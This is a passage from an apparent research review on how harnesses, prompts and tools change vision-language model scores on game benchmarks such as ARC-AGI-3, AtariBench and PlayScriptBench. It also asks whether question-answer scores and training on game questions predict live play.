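| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Scores are 36 points higher with the adapter than with the standard harness at maximum effort, and 60 points higher at medium effort. More reasoning raises the score a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, where scores are already close to the maximum. This is probably because a model using the standard harness loses its reasoning after each action and has to repeat much of it, which it does better when it reasons longer. The standard harness also costs more, because a model that understands a game less well takes more actions. Memorized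 solutions probably don't explain the 99.9% score, since these games are unpublished.

ARC Prize released its 2026 results on December 4. According to the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. The report doesn't say which set of games these scores are from, but it was probably the semi-private set, which ARC Prize used for its September figures.

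The competition has a separate ranking. Entrants build their own harness around a model that has to run offline on limited hardware, and ARC Prize keeps the games hidden so that nobody can memorize them. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on Kaggle's public leaderboard. That leaderboard ranked entries during the contest and is unrelated to the 25 public games.

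Frieder's system runs a compressed open model with 176 billion parameters on a single graphics card for nine hours. The model uses short series of actions to test its guesses about a game, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that remain available when its context fills up. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component.

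### VISTA adds one piece at a time

Han and colleagues took the harness apart more finely than OpenAI did. Their VISTA harness shows the model pictures of the game, stores every frame and lets the model zoom in on any part of any earlier frame. The model can also read exact color values and keep two files of notes. VISTA itself contains no trained model, so its tools only return what is already in the pictures. The team built it up in steps and tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 after each step:

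| Harness | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness with text grids, published result | 13.33 | |
| Pictures instead of text grids | 47.32 | +34.0 |
| More actions and more time allowed | 51.66 | +4.3 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 | +14.2 |
| Two files of notes | 70.05 | +4.2 |
| All frames stored, with zoom and look-back | 94.10 | +24.1 |
| Exact color values | 99.00 | +4.9 |

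The steps after the first are directly comparable. The first appears to be the largest, but Han and colleagues used different software from ARC Prize, which measured the 13.33, and they treat that score only as an outside reference.

The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the changes are made. In the bare harness, pictures had seemed to add 34 points over text grids. When Han and colleagues put text grids back into the finished harness, the score stayed about the same, although the model took slightly more actions. A picture takes up about 308 tokens (the units in which a model processes its input) and a text grid about 4,000, so pictures leave room for much more of the game's history in a harness that soon runs out of space. This advantage mostly disappears once the harness stores everything, though text still uses more than twice as many tokens per game.

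Han and colleagues also used the finished harness to test the effect of 3D more cleanly than OmniGameArena's two obstacle courses did. They redrew the same ARC-AGI-3 games in 3D and kept the model and harness the same. The model still completed most of the levels, but its score fell from 99.00 to 84.12 and its number of actions more than doubled, from 9,126 to 20,640.

Claude Opus 5.0 scored 100.00 with VISTA and 40.68 with the official harness, at slightly lower reasoning effort. An open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 66.93 with VISTA, so models still perform differently with the same harness.

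Han and colleagues then used VISTA, nearly unchanged, on GameWorld, AI GameStore and BabyVision, a fixed set of questions about still pictures. The 39 BabyVision questions they used, out of 388, require the model to find its way through a maze or follow tangled lines. In the official version of BabyVision, the model sees the picture once and then answers, while VISTA lets it zoom in first. All the VISTA scores in the next table are for GPT-5.6 Sol.

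| Benchmark | Form | Comparison score | With VISTA | What changed | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Live | 47.3 (pictures, few other aids) | 99.0 | Harness | 100 |
| GameWorld, progress | Live | 41.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 79.3% | Model and harness | 64.1% (novice) |
| AI GameStore, public games | Live | 9.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 120 to 149 | Model and harness | 100 |
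| BabyVision, 39 questions | Fixed questions | 41.0% | 63.2% | Harness | 92.3% |

Han and colleagues report that VISTA also clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol in a minimal harness on GameWorld and AI GameStore, so part of those gains comes from the harness. The comparison scores in the table come from older models, so they overstate the harness's share of the gains.

Only the ARC-AGI-3 and BabyVision rows hold the model fixed. VISTA raised the ARC-AGI-3 score to nearly perfect and removed a little over a third of the errors on BabyVision. The comparison is rough because an RHAE score is not a percentage of correct answers, but a larger gain on ARC-AGI-3 makes sense, since a good harness preserves what the model learned hundreds of moves earlier in a long game. A question about one picture has no earlier moves to remember, so only the zoom can help.

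### Does the harness belong in the score?

One view is that a benchmark should test a model together with its harness, the software around it, because nobody uses a model without one. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products, because its models learned to work that way in training. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning creates a condition that is rare elsewhere. On this view, 99.9% is the useful figure for GPT-6 Astra, and 62.7% mainly shows how much deleting the reasoning lowers the score.

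The opposing view is that the harness makes the model harder to measure. ARC Prize chose a generic harness because it makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. With the provider adapter, each model runs with its company's own features, so the scores rank combinations of model and software. The standard harness also still separates the best models, which scored 81.2%, 70.3% and 49.8% on it in December, while two of them scored 100% and 97.5% with the adapter. Deciding which notes to keep is also a useful ability, although testing it isn't quite the same as testing how well a model learns new games.

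A generic setup can still favor one company's models, because the same rule about discarding reasoning can hurt some companies' models more than others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded with a compromise that bans harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost. He accepts that this creates a "potential parity issue" between companies.

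VISTA shows that this rule can be hard to apply. Its tools are general and also worked on other benchmarks. But its prompt for ARC-AGI-3 includes the instruction to "complete the game with as few game actions as possible", which is what the score rewards. By contrast, OpenAI says that models in its own test did not know how they would be scored. The instruction may have made little difference, but it gives the model knowledge about the benchmark.

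Testers can also raise a score by rerunning only the games that went badly and keeping the better result. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. It scored 98.98% on the public games using two models. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, then the stronger Claude Fable 5 replayed any game that had scored below 80, and the higher score counted.

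A low score with one harness shows only that the model failed in that setup. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3%, for example, turned out to be a poor measure of what it could do. A high score is stronger evidence about the model, provided that the harness doesn't do the playing. VISTA returns old pictures, which the model still has to interpret. The Minecraft tools that find a path and fight the dragon do part of the player's job, so a high score with them shows less about the model. Both count as harnesses, so a benchmark that reports only "with harness" leaves out a large difference. Reporting scores with a minimal harness and a strong one side by side, as ARC Prize does, is the most informative option and requires only an extra run.

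### Prompts and tools in fixed question sets

A fixed question set needs no software to carry out moves, but testers still choose how much a model may reason, what input it receives and which tools it has. These choices can affect scores as much as the harness does in a live environment. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Game2Real-Bench by about 41 points, more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses at maximum effort. The number of video frames a model received also had a large effect on GameplayQA scores.

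The best evidence on tools comes from BabyVision, and it is limited. On 39 questions, the official version got 16 right, and VISTA got 24, 24 and 26 right in three runs. Each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the average gain of 22 points is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Han and colleagues also chose only two of the benchmark's 22 question types, both of which require following a thin line or path through a picture. Zooming in probably helps more with these than with typical game questions, such as counting the flags on a Minesweeper board.

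Little work has measured how prompt wording affects results on game question sets. In live play, models did better with GAMEBoT's strategy prompts. A single question leaves less room for such advice, but a prompt could still tell a model to write down the position of each piece before it answers. Testing this on GameQA would take little work because the questions and answer key already exist. A tester would only have to run the same model with several prompts and report the spread in scores.

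## Studies that compare answering with playing

The best evidence on whether question scores predict play comes from testing the same models on both questions and live play, preferably with the same game. ING-VP came close to this by having models write out a whole solution, which resembles answering a question, and also play move by move. Neither format was reliably easier.

### Six board games, four tests each

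Wang, Zhuang and Wu (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?*, built LVLM-Playground from tic-tac-toe, Reversi, Sudoku, Minesweeper, chess and Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row on a 15-by-15 board. Each game has four tests:

- **Perceiving.** The model copies the board into a grid of numbers, such as 1 for X, 0 for O and −1 for an empty square. The score is the share of squares it gets right.
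- **Question answering.** The model answers multiple-choice questions, such as which square holds a circle. The game program generates the answers.
- **Rule following.** The model sees a random position and has to name a legal move.
- **Full play.** The model plays from screenshots, against a search program if the game has two players. After three invalid moves it loses.

One study tested eight models from 2024. Its play score gives credit for valid moves and partial progress as well as the result, because most of the models couldn't finish a game.

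Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If $d$ is the difference between a model's rank on the questions and its rank in play, and there are $n$ models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In Minesweeper, GPT-4o ranked fifth on the questions and first in play, which adds $4^2 = 16$ to the sum of squared rank differences. The sum over all eight models is 64, so $\rho = 1 - 384/504 = 0.24$. The table gives the same calculation for each game, with a small correction for ties.

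| Game | Best at questions | Best at play | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 84.3% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 31.0 | 0.75 |
| Reversi | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 69.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100.7 | 0.79 |
| Sudoku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 69.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22.5 | 0.60 |
| Minesweeper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 77.8% | GPT-4o, 82.8 | 0.24 |
| Gomoku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46.7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 66.7 | 0.83 |
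| Chess | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65.6% | GPT-4o, 70.8 | 0.95 |

All six correlations are positive, so the question scores give some information about play. Much of that information comes from the gap between the three commercial models and the five small open ones. In four of the six games, every commercial model outplayed every open model. The three commercial models ranked in the same order on the questions as in play only in Gomoku. A random order would also match in about one game out of six, because three models can be ordered in six ways.

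In Reversi, all five open models scored exactly 40.0 in play, the score for the starting position. Their question scores ranged from 24.4% to 40.9%, but the play test couldn't show whether those differences mattered for play.

GPT-4o's scores on the perceiving test did not predict its play well. It got 19.5% of the squares right in Reversi, worse than random guessing, and 1.3% in Gomoku, yet it had the second-best play score in Reversi and the third-best in Gomoku. It often replied that it couldn't read the image. The Gomoku test also requires a grid of 225 numbers, and some models wrote a grid of the wrong size. A low score may therefore mean that a model is bad at long, rigidly formatted answers, which it doesn't need when it names one move.

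The link between answering questions and playing well is weakest in Minesweeper. Claude scored 77.8% on the Minesweeper questions, which include reading the number on a given square, while GPT-4o scored 43.6%. The link may be weak because luck matters more in Minesweeper than in the other games, since a single click can open a large safe area or hit a mine. With only eight models, the weak link could also be due to chance.

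### Atari questions taken from real play

The models in LVLM-Playground are old, and its games wait for the player. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 fast games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Each run lasts 30 seconds of game time, and the game pauses while the model computes. At each turn, the model gets the current frame, its last three turns, and up to three recent turns in which it scored or lost a life. It replies with one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second.

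The study also includes questions about frames from recorded runs of ten of the games. In *Fishing Derby*, where the player lowers a line to catch fish, the model has to say how many yellow fish there are (perception), which way the deepest fish is moving (motion), and which way the line should move to catch it (decision). Each game has two perception questions, two motion questions and one decision question. The decision question has a short version and a long version that includes advice on the game, so there are 60 variants across the ten games.

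Across all the models and reasoning settings, accuracy was 61–100% on perception, 47–74% on motion and 48–94% on decisions. The table shows one setting for each of five models.

| Model and reasoning effort | Perception | Motion | Decision | All questions | Average rank in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% | 94% | 86.3% | One of the top two models |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% | 82% | 83.7% | One of the top two models |
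| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 98% | 64% | 88% | 83.3% | Below the top two |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65% | 72% | 67% | 68.0% | Below the top two |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 88% | 51% | 48% | 62.3% | Below the top two |

The two best players also have the two best question scores, but Gemini 3 Flash is less than half a point behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the question set is too small for that difference to be meaningful. It has only 20 different motion questions, and asking each one five times doesn't add new ones, so a motion score has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

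Play separates the two Gemini models more clearly, at least in one game. Fu and colleagues published average scores in three games that also appear in the question set:

| Model | All questions | Breakout | Fishing Derby | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 83.7% | 4.5 | −8.4 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 83.3% | 3.7 | −7.2 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 62.3% | 2.3 | −9.0 | 18.0 |

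In *Pac-Man*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash, a gap of about three standard errors, although their question scores are almost equal. In *Fishing Derby*, the three models played about equally badly, although their question scores differ by up to 21 points. *Breakout* is the only game in which the models rank in the same order as on the questions.

The decision questions are easier than the decisions in play. The *Fishing Derby* question names the fish to catch and offers two answers, left or right, so random guessing would be right half the time. During play, the model has to choose a fish, follow its movement and decide how long to hold each direction. GPT-5.4 scored 94% on the question, so it can usually find the right direction when the target is given.

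Both formats point to a weakness in judging motion. On the questions, most models did worse on motion than on perception. For play, GPT-5.6 Sol judged 300 turns by three of the models and found 106 failures. Of these, 41 involved misjudging how something was moving, 27 were errors in decisions or control, 19 were errors about where things were relative to one another, and 15 were failures to see or identify an object. GPT-5.6 Sol got 93% of the diagnostic questions right, so some of its labels are probably wrong, but finding more motion errors than perception errors is consistent with the question results.

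Not every misreading leads to a bad move. Of 100 failed turns by GPT-5.4, the judge attributed 66 to a wrong idea of the current situation. This led to a wrong action in 46 of the 66, and in most of the other 20 the action was still reasonable. A misreading that doesn't change the move counts as an error in a question set but not in a game.

### Asking again without the history

During play, a model receives each frame with a record of earlier frames and actions, which a typical question doesn't include. Fu and colleagues tested whether this record makes models worse at reading the current frame. In *Freeway*, for example, where a chicken crosses a busy road, GPT-5.4 said a blue car was still to the right of the chicken after the car had passed to the left. The description matched earlier frames in the same prompt.

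They collected 28 turns in which a model had misjudged where things were and asked the model again in two ways:

| What the model received | Still made a spatial error |
|---|---|
| The complete original prompt, with the history | 11 of 28 (39.3%) |
| The current frame and instructions only | 3 of 28 (10.7%) |

The published statistics imply that ten of the turns went wrong only with the history and two only without it. If the history made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is moderately strong evidence that old information interferes with seeing the current state. The short prompt removed both old text and old pictures, so the experiment doesn't show which of them interfered.

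All 28 turns had already gone wrong once, so these rates aren't general error rates. With the complete prompt, 17 of the 28 errors disappeared when the model answered again. Many perception errors in play are therefore unstable, so a single answer to a single question gives only a rough idea of what a model can see.

The length of the history also affects play. In one variant, the prompt contained everything that had happened in the run, up to about 100,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash then did nothing in 48.8% of its turns in the second half of *Breakout* runs, compared with 0.7% with the short, selected history. A question about a single frame couldn't reveal this problem. Questions could test for it if they included the same history, but they would be longer and more expensive.

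### Two correlations that seem to disagree

Two studies from 2026 report rank correlations across about a dozen models and reach opposite conclusions. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) presents its question set as a substitute for live tests that uses fewer resources. The set contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 23 existing datasets, with 200 each on web use, robotics, first-person video, games and spatial planning. The game questions come from four sources, including GameQA.

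Gupta and colleagues compared models' scores on five groups of questions with results from SpatialWorld, a live benchmark in which models act in simulated environments. Across 12 models, scores on the spatial-planning questions had a rank correlation of 0.895 with scores on SpatialWorld's "Physical" track. The game questions and the other three groups had lower correlations with SpatialWorld. These results provide little evidence about whether game questions predict game play, because SpatialWorld tests spatial tasks and the study didn't compare the game questions with a live game benchmark.

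Some of the 0.895 probably reflects stronger models doing better on almost everything. In AgentVQA's main results, which cover 22 models and settings, the game questions and the spatial-planning questions have a rank correlation of 0.86 (calculated from the published scores), although they are about different things. Subject matter still seems to count, since AgentVQA's overall ranking had a correlation of only 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, and 0.44 with a test of reading charts.

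The low correlation comes from PlayScriptBench, which Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (they are a different team from the one that built GameQA). A model in PlayScriptBench doesn't choose moves one at a time. It writes a program, and the program plays. There are 16 browser games, including *Snake*, *Tetris* and *Flappy Bird*. The benchmark gives each model two main scores:

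- **Observation** measures the model's code for finding objects in a screenshot and for turning their positions into useful facts, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.
- **Strategy** measures how well the model's playing program does when the benchmark supplies the correct state of the game.

The rank correlation between observation and strategy was 0.340 across 13 models (p = 0.255). The paper concludes that they are "largely independent capabilities".

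The uncertainty in a correlation $r$ over $n$ models can be estimated with Fisher's transformation, which is only approximate for ranks:

$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - 3}}$$

For PlayScriptBench, $z$ is 0.354 with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.316. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so $z$ ranges from −0.266 to 0.974, which converts to correlations from −0.26 to 0.75. For the spatial questions in AgentVQA, $z$ is 1.447 with a standard error of 0.333, and the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.66 to 0.97.

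PlayScriptBench reports a correlation of 0.340 between observation and strategy (p = 0.255), but 13 models are too few to rule out a correlation of zero. The data also can't establish that the two are independent, because the confidence interval includes a correlation of 0.7. If the measured value stayed at 0.340, it would take about 34 models to rule out zero at the usual 5% level.

A single model can also change the correlation substantially. GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first on observation but came eleventh on strategy, and excluding it raises the correlation from 0.34 across all 13 models to 0.54 across the other 12 (calculated from the published scores).

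The two results probably differ, since the gap between the two values of $z$ is about 2.4 standard errors. But PlayScriptBench's observation score depends on the code a model writes to find objects, not on its answers to questions. A model may see a yellow ball and still write code that looks for the wrong range of yellow, a mistake that Tong, Zhang and colleagues found often. Their results suggest that writing such code is much harder than looking. Qwen 3.6 Plus had a strategy score of 0.600 when the benchmark supplied the correct state, and 0.052 when its program had to rely on its own code for finding objects. It scored 0.357 when it looked at screenshots and chose each move itself.

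The strategy score also doesn't measure how well a model sees, because the model is given the correct state. The two scores could therefore have a low correlation even if seeing mattered greatly in ordinary play, and the drop from 0.600 to 0.052 suggests that it does. GPT-5.6 Luna's score likewise fell from 0.255 to 0.013.

### The same order at any level of play

A high rank correlation means that two tests put the models in a similar order, but it doesn't show how well any of them play. Suppose three models answer 60%, 70% and 80% of questions correctly and finish 1%, 2% and 3% of their games. The rank correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if they finished 70%, 80% and 90% of their games.

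In *Flappy Bird*, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, the best programs in PlayScriptBench averaged one point per run, even though the programs were given the exact position of every object. The strategy score sets the best model in each game to 1 and the worst to 0, so that average of one point earns the maximum score. The ranking may be right, but someone who saw only the ranking could think the top model plays the game well.

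Fu and colleagues compared the VLMs in AtariBench with programs that had learned individual games by trial and error. These programs were available for 16 of the 20 games and beat every VLM in 14 of those 16. GPT-5.4 answered 94% of the decision questions correctly and was among the best VLMs in play, but it was still well behind these programs.

A developer choosing which of ten models to test further needs only their ranking, which a matched question set may provide. But a studio that wants to know whether a model can finish the first level of its game has to let the model play.

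### Telling the model what is on the screen

Correlations can't show whether poor seeing causes poor play. Researchers can test this by correcting what the model sees and measuring how much its play improves. Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, did this with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three Atari games, a shooting task in the 3D game *Doom*, and a simulated kitchen in which the model collects food. They compared four conditions:

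- the picture alone,
- the picture and a list of objects with coordinates that the model had written itself,
- the picture and a correct list from the game's memory,
- the correct list without the picture.

They also scored the models' own lists of objects against the correct ones on 100 frames per Atari game. The F1 score combines the share of real objects that a model lists with the share of its listed objects that are really there, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows the F1 scores beside the points in *Space Invaders*, where the player shoots at rows of aliens.

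| Model | F1 score | Picture alone | With its own list | With the correct list | Correct list, no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.715 | 80 | 150 | 175 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.189 | 95 | 80 | 170 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.124 | 130 | 65 | 185 | 105 |

Adding a correct list of object positions to the picture improved play for all three models in all five environments. Baghel and Chopra ran most conditions only twice, so the size of each gain is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to produce a pattern this consistent. Poor knowledge of these positions was therefore one cause of poor play.

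The models' own lists helped only when they were accurate. Claude's play improved in every environment, but GPT-4o and Gemini got worse in *Space Invaders* and *Doom*, where their lists apparently contained too many errors. To measure the effect of errors, Baghel and Chopra added random noise to the correct coordinates. In *Breakout*, noise of about a tenth of the screen's size lowered Claude's average from 5.0 to 4.3 and GPT-4o's from 5.0 to 4.0. Doubling the noise lowered the averages to 3.4 and 3.0. *Space Invaders* scores didn't fall steadily, perhaps because a shot in any direction often hits one of the many aliens.

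The ability to list objects did not predict how well models played from the picture alone. Claude was by far the best at listing objects but the worst player in all five environments, while GPT-4o was the worst at listing and the best player in all five. With three models, the ranking in one environment would be completely reversed by chance one time in six, and all five environments test the same three models, so this is weak evidence of a general rule. But it does show that a model can have a skill and fail to use it. Claude could locate the paddle and the ball when asked, yet it scored 0 in *Breakout* from the picture alone and 12 once its own list of objects was added to the prompt. Similarly, the models in BALROG identified rotten food as dangerous but still ate it.

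A perception score also depends on how the tester prepares the picture. Claude's average F1 on the Atari games rose from about 0.31 at the console's original size of 160 by 210 pixels to 0.68 after Baghel and Chopra enlarged the frames to 1280 by 720. Enlarging adds no detail, so a tester who used only the original frames would have greatly underestimated what Claude can see.

Models usually played worse with the correct list of coordinates alone than with the list and the picture. Claude and GPT-4o both scored 0 in *Breakout* without the picture. In BALROG, by contrast, pictures made some models play worse, perhaps because its text already describes the scene, while a model given only coordinates has to work the scene out from them.

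### Correct positions and no safe move

Baghel and Chopra gave the models only the current frame and the objects in it, so no model could tell which way the ball was moving. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, measured how much such missing information hurts performance in their own version of Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. They used a single open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a harness that keeps a map, proposes routes, and rejects any that a ghost could cut off.

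In all 431 moments examined from four games, the harness worked from screenshots and ordinary game feedback, and its record of the player's position and the remaining pellets was correct. Yet in 292 of them, the safety check rejected every action it tested, usually because a ghost's direction was unknown and the harness had to allow for the worst case.

| Information supplied to the safety check | Moments with every tested action rejected |
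|---|---|
| What the harness had worked out | 292 of 431 |
| Plus the ghosts' exact positions within their squares | 292 of 431 |
| Plus the ghosts' true headings | 92 of 431 |

More precise positions changed nothing, but the ghosts' correct headings removed about two thirds of the dead ends. The system would have correctly answered questions about where the player and the pellets were at all 431 moments, but a question about which way each ghost was moving would have exposed the problem. Because the test covers only single moments, it doesn't show how many more games the system would finish with the right headings.

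A misreading can also affect play after the system has moved on to a new picture. In one game, the system placed the player one square away from the true position, on a wall. Because the player can't stand inside a wall, the harness changed that square to open floor on its map. The next reading of the player's position was correct, but the map stayed wrong, so later routes could run through the wall. On a question set, this misreading would lower the score by one point. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often errors spread this way.

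Changing the harness can also change a model's play a great deal, while its answers to questions about a screenshot would stay the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues used an earlier version of the harness that read positions directly from the game. They improved its safety rules and made it stick to a chosen route, without changing the model's weights. Wins on one map rose from 40 to 62 out of 64 games with three extra lives, and from 7 to 27 with none.

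### How far matched content explains the differences

Whether questions and play cover the same content may explain only part of the conflicting results. Gupta and colleagues found that their spatial questions agreed with a live spatial benchmark better than their other questions did. But LVLM-Playground matches content even more closely, using the same boards for questions and play, and its correlations range from 0.24 to 0.95.

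| Comparison | What the question or perception score tests | What the play score includes | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVQA and SpatialWorld | Spatial relations in other scenes | Seeing and acting | 0.895, 12 models |
| LVLM-Playground | The same kind of board | Seeing, rules and strategy | 0.24 to 0.95, 8 models |
| PlayScriptBench | Code that finds objects | Strategy, with the correct state supplied | 0.340, 13 models |
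| *See, Symbolize, Act* | Lists of the objects in a frame | Seeing and acting from one frame | Reversed, 3 models |

For question scores to predict play, the questions must cover the same game and test whatever limits the model's play. In the Pac-Man study, the limit was knowledge of how the ghosts move, so questions about positions would have missed the problem even though they covered the same game. PlayScriptBench removes visual perception from its play score, so a perception score can predict little about it. Claude 4 Sonnet was limited by its failure to use what it could see, which questions that ask directly about the picture can't detect.

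The choice of models matters as much as the choice of questions, because a wide range of abilities raises the correlation between almost any two tests, as in Game2Real-Bench. When the models are close in strength, little correlation may remain, as with LVLM-Playground's three commercial models.

Noise in play lowers the correlation further. If repeated play tests correlate at 0.7 and repeated question tests at 0.9, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.79 ($\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.9}$). PlaySuite's ranking of models was unstable even with 50 games, which suggests that noise of this size is realistic for benchmarks with 10 or 20.

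Adding models would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. With 30 models, a measured correlation of 0.7 would still have a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.85. A better experiment would compare answers with moves within a single run. At each turn, a tester would ask the model about the current frame, with the same history it has when it moves, and record whether the move was good. A few runs would give hundreds of answer-move pairs for each model and show directly whether moves are worse when answers are wrong. The question would have to go to a separate copy of the model, because writing down an answer can change the move that follows, as it did for Claude in *Breakout*. GAMEBoT came closest to this design, but it used no pictures and no separate copy for the questions.

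## Training experiments: does practice on one kind of test carry over

Correlations between question scores and play scores are hard to interpret because stronger models tend to do better at both. Training experiments avoid this problem by giving one model practice on one test and measuring how its scores on other tests change. If practice on questions makes the model play better, the two tests probably share some ability. If it raises only the question score, a higher question score doesn't necessarily mean better play. This evidence isn't conclusive, because practice can also change general habits, such as how long a model reasons or how reliably it follows an answer format.

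In reinforcement learning on answers, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program or a second model marks each one right or wrong. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the correct ones more likely.

### Five thousand game questions

Tong and colleagues trained several small VLMs this way on 5,000 GameQA questions, with 12 answers per question. They tested the models on seven general benchmarks, which cover visual mathematics, charts and college-level questions with images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score rose by 2.33 points in the 2025 preprint and by 2.65 points, from 50.00 to 52.65, in the 2026 version, which reports averages over five runs of each test. The 32-billion-parameter version scores 60.70, so the training closed about a quarter of the gap between the two sizes.

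The gain is small but almost certainly real, since all 21 scores in the 2026 paper (three models on seven benchmarks) rose. The preprint also included a fourth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which gained the least (1.04 points) and is missing from the later version.

On the ten held-out games, the gains ranged from 1.16 to 3.82 points. Each score is based on about 5,000 questions and has a standard error of roughly 0.65 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, though the largest are clear.

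A more useful comparison is with practice on something other than games. The preprint gives these gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Practice questions | Gain on general benchmarks | Gain on held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from GameQA | 2.37 | 2.78 |
| 8,000 from MultiMath (geometry and other mathematics) | 2.87 | 1.29 |
| 8,000 from Multimodal-Open-R1 (mostly geometry) | 1.92 | 1.24 |
| 8,000 from MAVIS (geometry and functions) | 1.59 | 0.52 |
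| 5,000 from GameQA and 8,000 from MultiMath | 3.29 | 3.84 |

MultiMath's half-point lead over GameQA on the general benchmarks means little. In a separate experiment on difficulty, training the same model on another sample of 5,000 GameQA questions produced a gain of 2.80, so results from two GameQA samples can differ by nearly half a point.

The last column is more useful for judging what the model learned. Training on mathematics questions improved results on unfamiliar games nearly half as much as training on game questions did. Training on game questions helped about as much with charts and mathematics as with unfamiliar games. Much of what carried over therefore seems to be general practice at reasoning about pictures, with a smaller part specific to games.

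Longer training supports the same conclusion. Tong and colleagues continued training to 20,000 questions. In the first stage, up to 5,000 questions, the model averaged 2.31 points above its starting level on the general benchmarks and 1.90 points above it on the practiced games. In the last stage, after 15,000 questions, it averaged 3.02 points above on the benchmarks and 12.91 on the games. The general gain came early and then nearly stopped, while the score on the practiced games kept rising.

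Training the model to copy worked solutions helped far more on the practiced games than on the held-out ones. After 20,000 solutions, the model scored 56.2% on the practiced games, nearly as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its average on the general benchmarks fell by 3.9 points.

### From answering to acting

The 2025 version of the paper tested the trained models only on questions. In the 2026 version, Tong and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-VL-7B play the six puzzles of ING-VP, where each move changes the next picture. Under the benchmark's original rules, the model scored zero both before and after training. They then switched to an easier setup, and the average completion rate rose from 12% to 24%:

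| Puzzle | In GameQA's training set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Yes | 18% | 36% |
| Sokoban | Yes | 13% | 15% |
| Tower of Hanoi | No | 26% | 62% |
| Sudoku | No (held-out game) | 12% | 24% |
| 15-puzzle | No | 2% | 4% |
| Eight queens | No | 0% | 0% |

This is direct evidence that practice answering questions can improve play. Oddly, though, half of the total gain comes from the Tower of Hanoi, which isn't in GameQA. Sokoban barely improved, even though the model had practiced Sokoban questions. The questions about where the player ends up may have taught it to follow given moves, which helps little when it has to choose its own moves and avoid pushing a box into a corner.

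The share of moves that brought the model closer to the goal also rose, from 49% to 54% in the maze and from 33% to 43% in the Tower of Hanoi. Even a small increase can double the completion rate in a maze, because a player can undo a mistake. If all the model's remaining moves take it farther away, it drifts slowly away from the exit at 49% and toward the exit at 54%.

The experiment compares the trained model only with the untrained one. A model trained on MultiMath might also have played better, so the result doesn't show that the improvement came from game questions in particular.

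### Single moves from Snake

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind LiveCraft) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two sets of 36,000 questions each. They describe the method as learning through game play, but the first set is a fixed set of questions about Snake positions, which a separate program saved while playing. Each item shows a ten-by-ten board with two snakes and some apples, gives the coordinates as text, and asks the model for the best and worst next moves. Items in the second set, Rotation, show an object before and after a turn and ask whether the turn was 90 or 180 degrees.

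After training, the model won nine of ten live Snake matches against its untrained version and 42 of 60 against six other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. That is too many wins to be luck, but ten matches against each opponent are too few to rank them.

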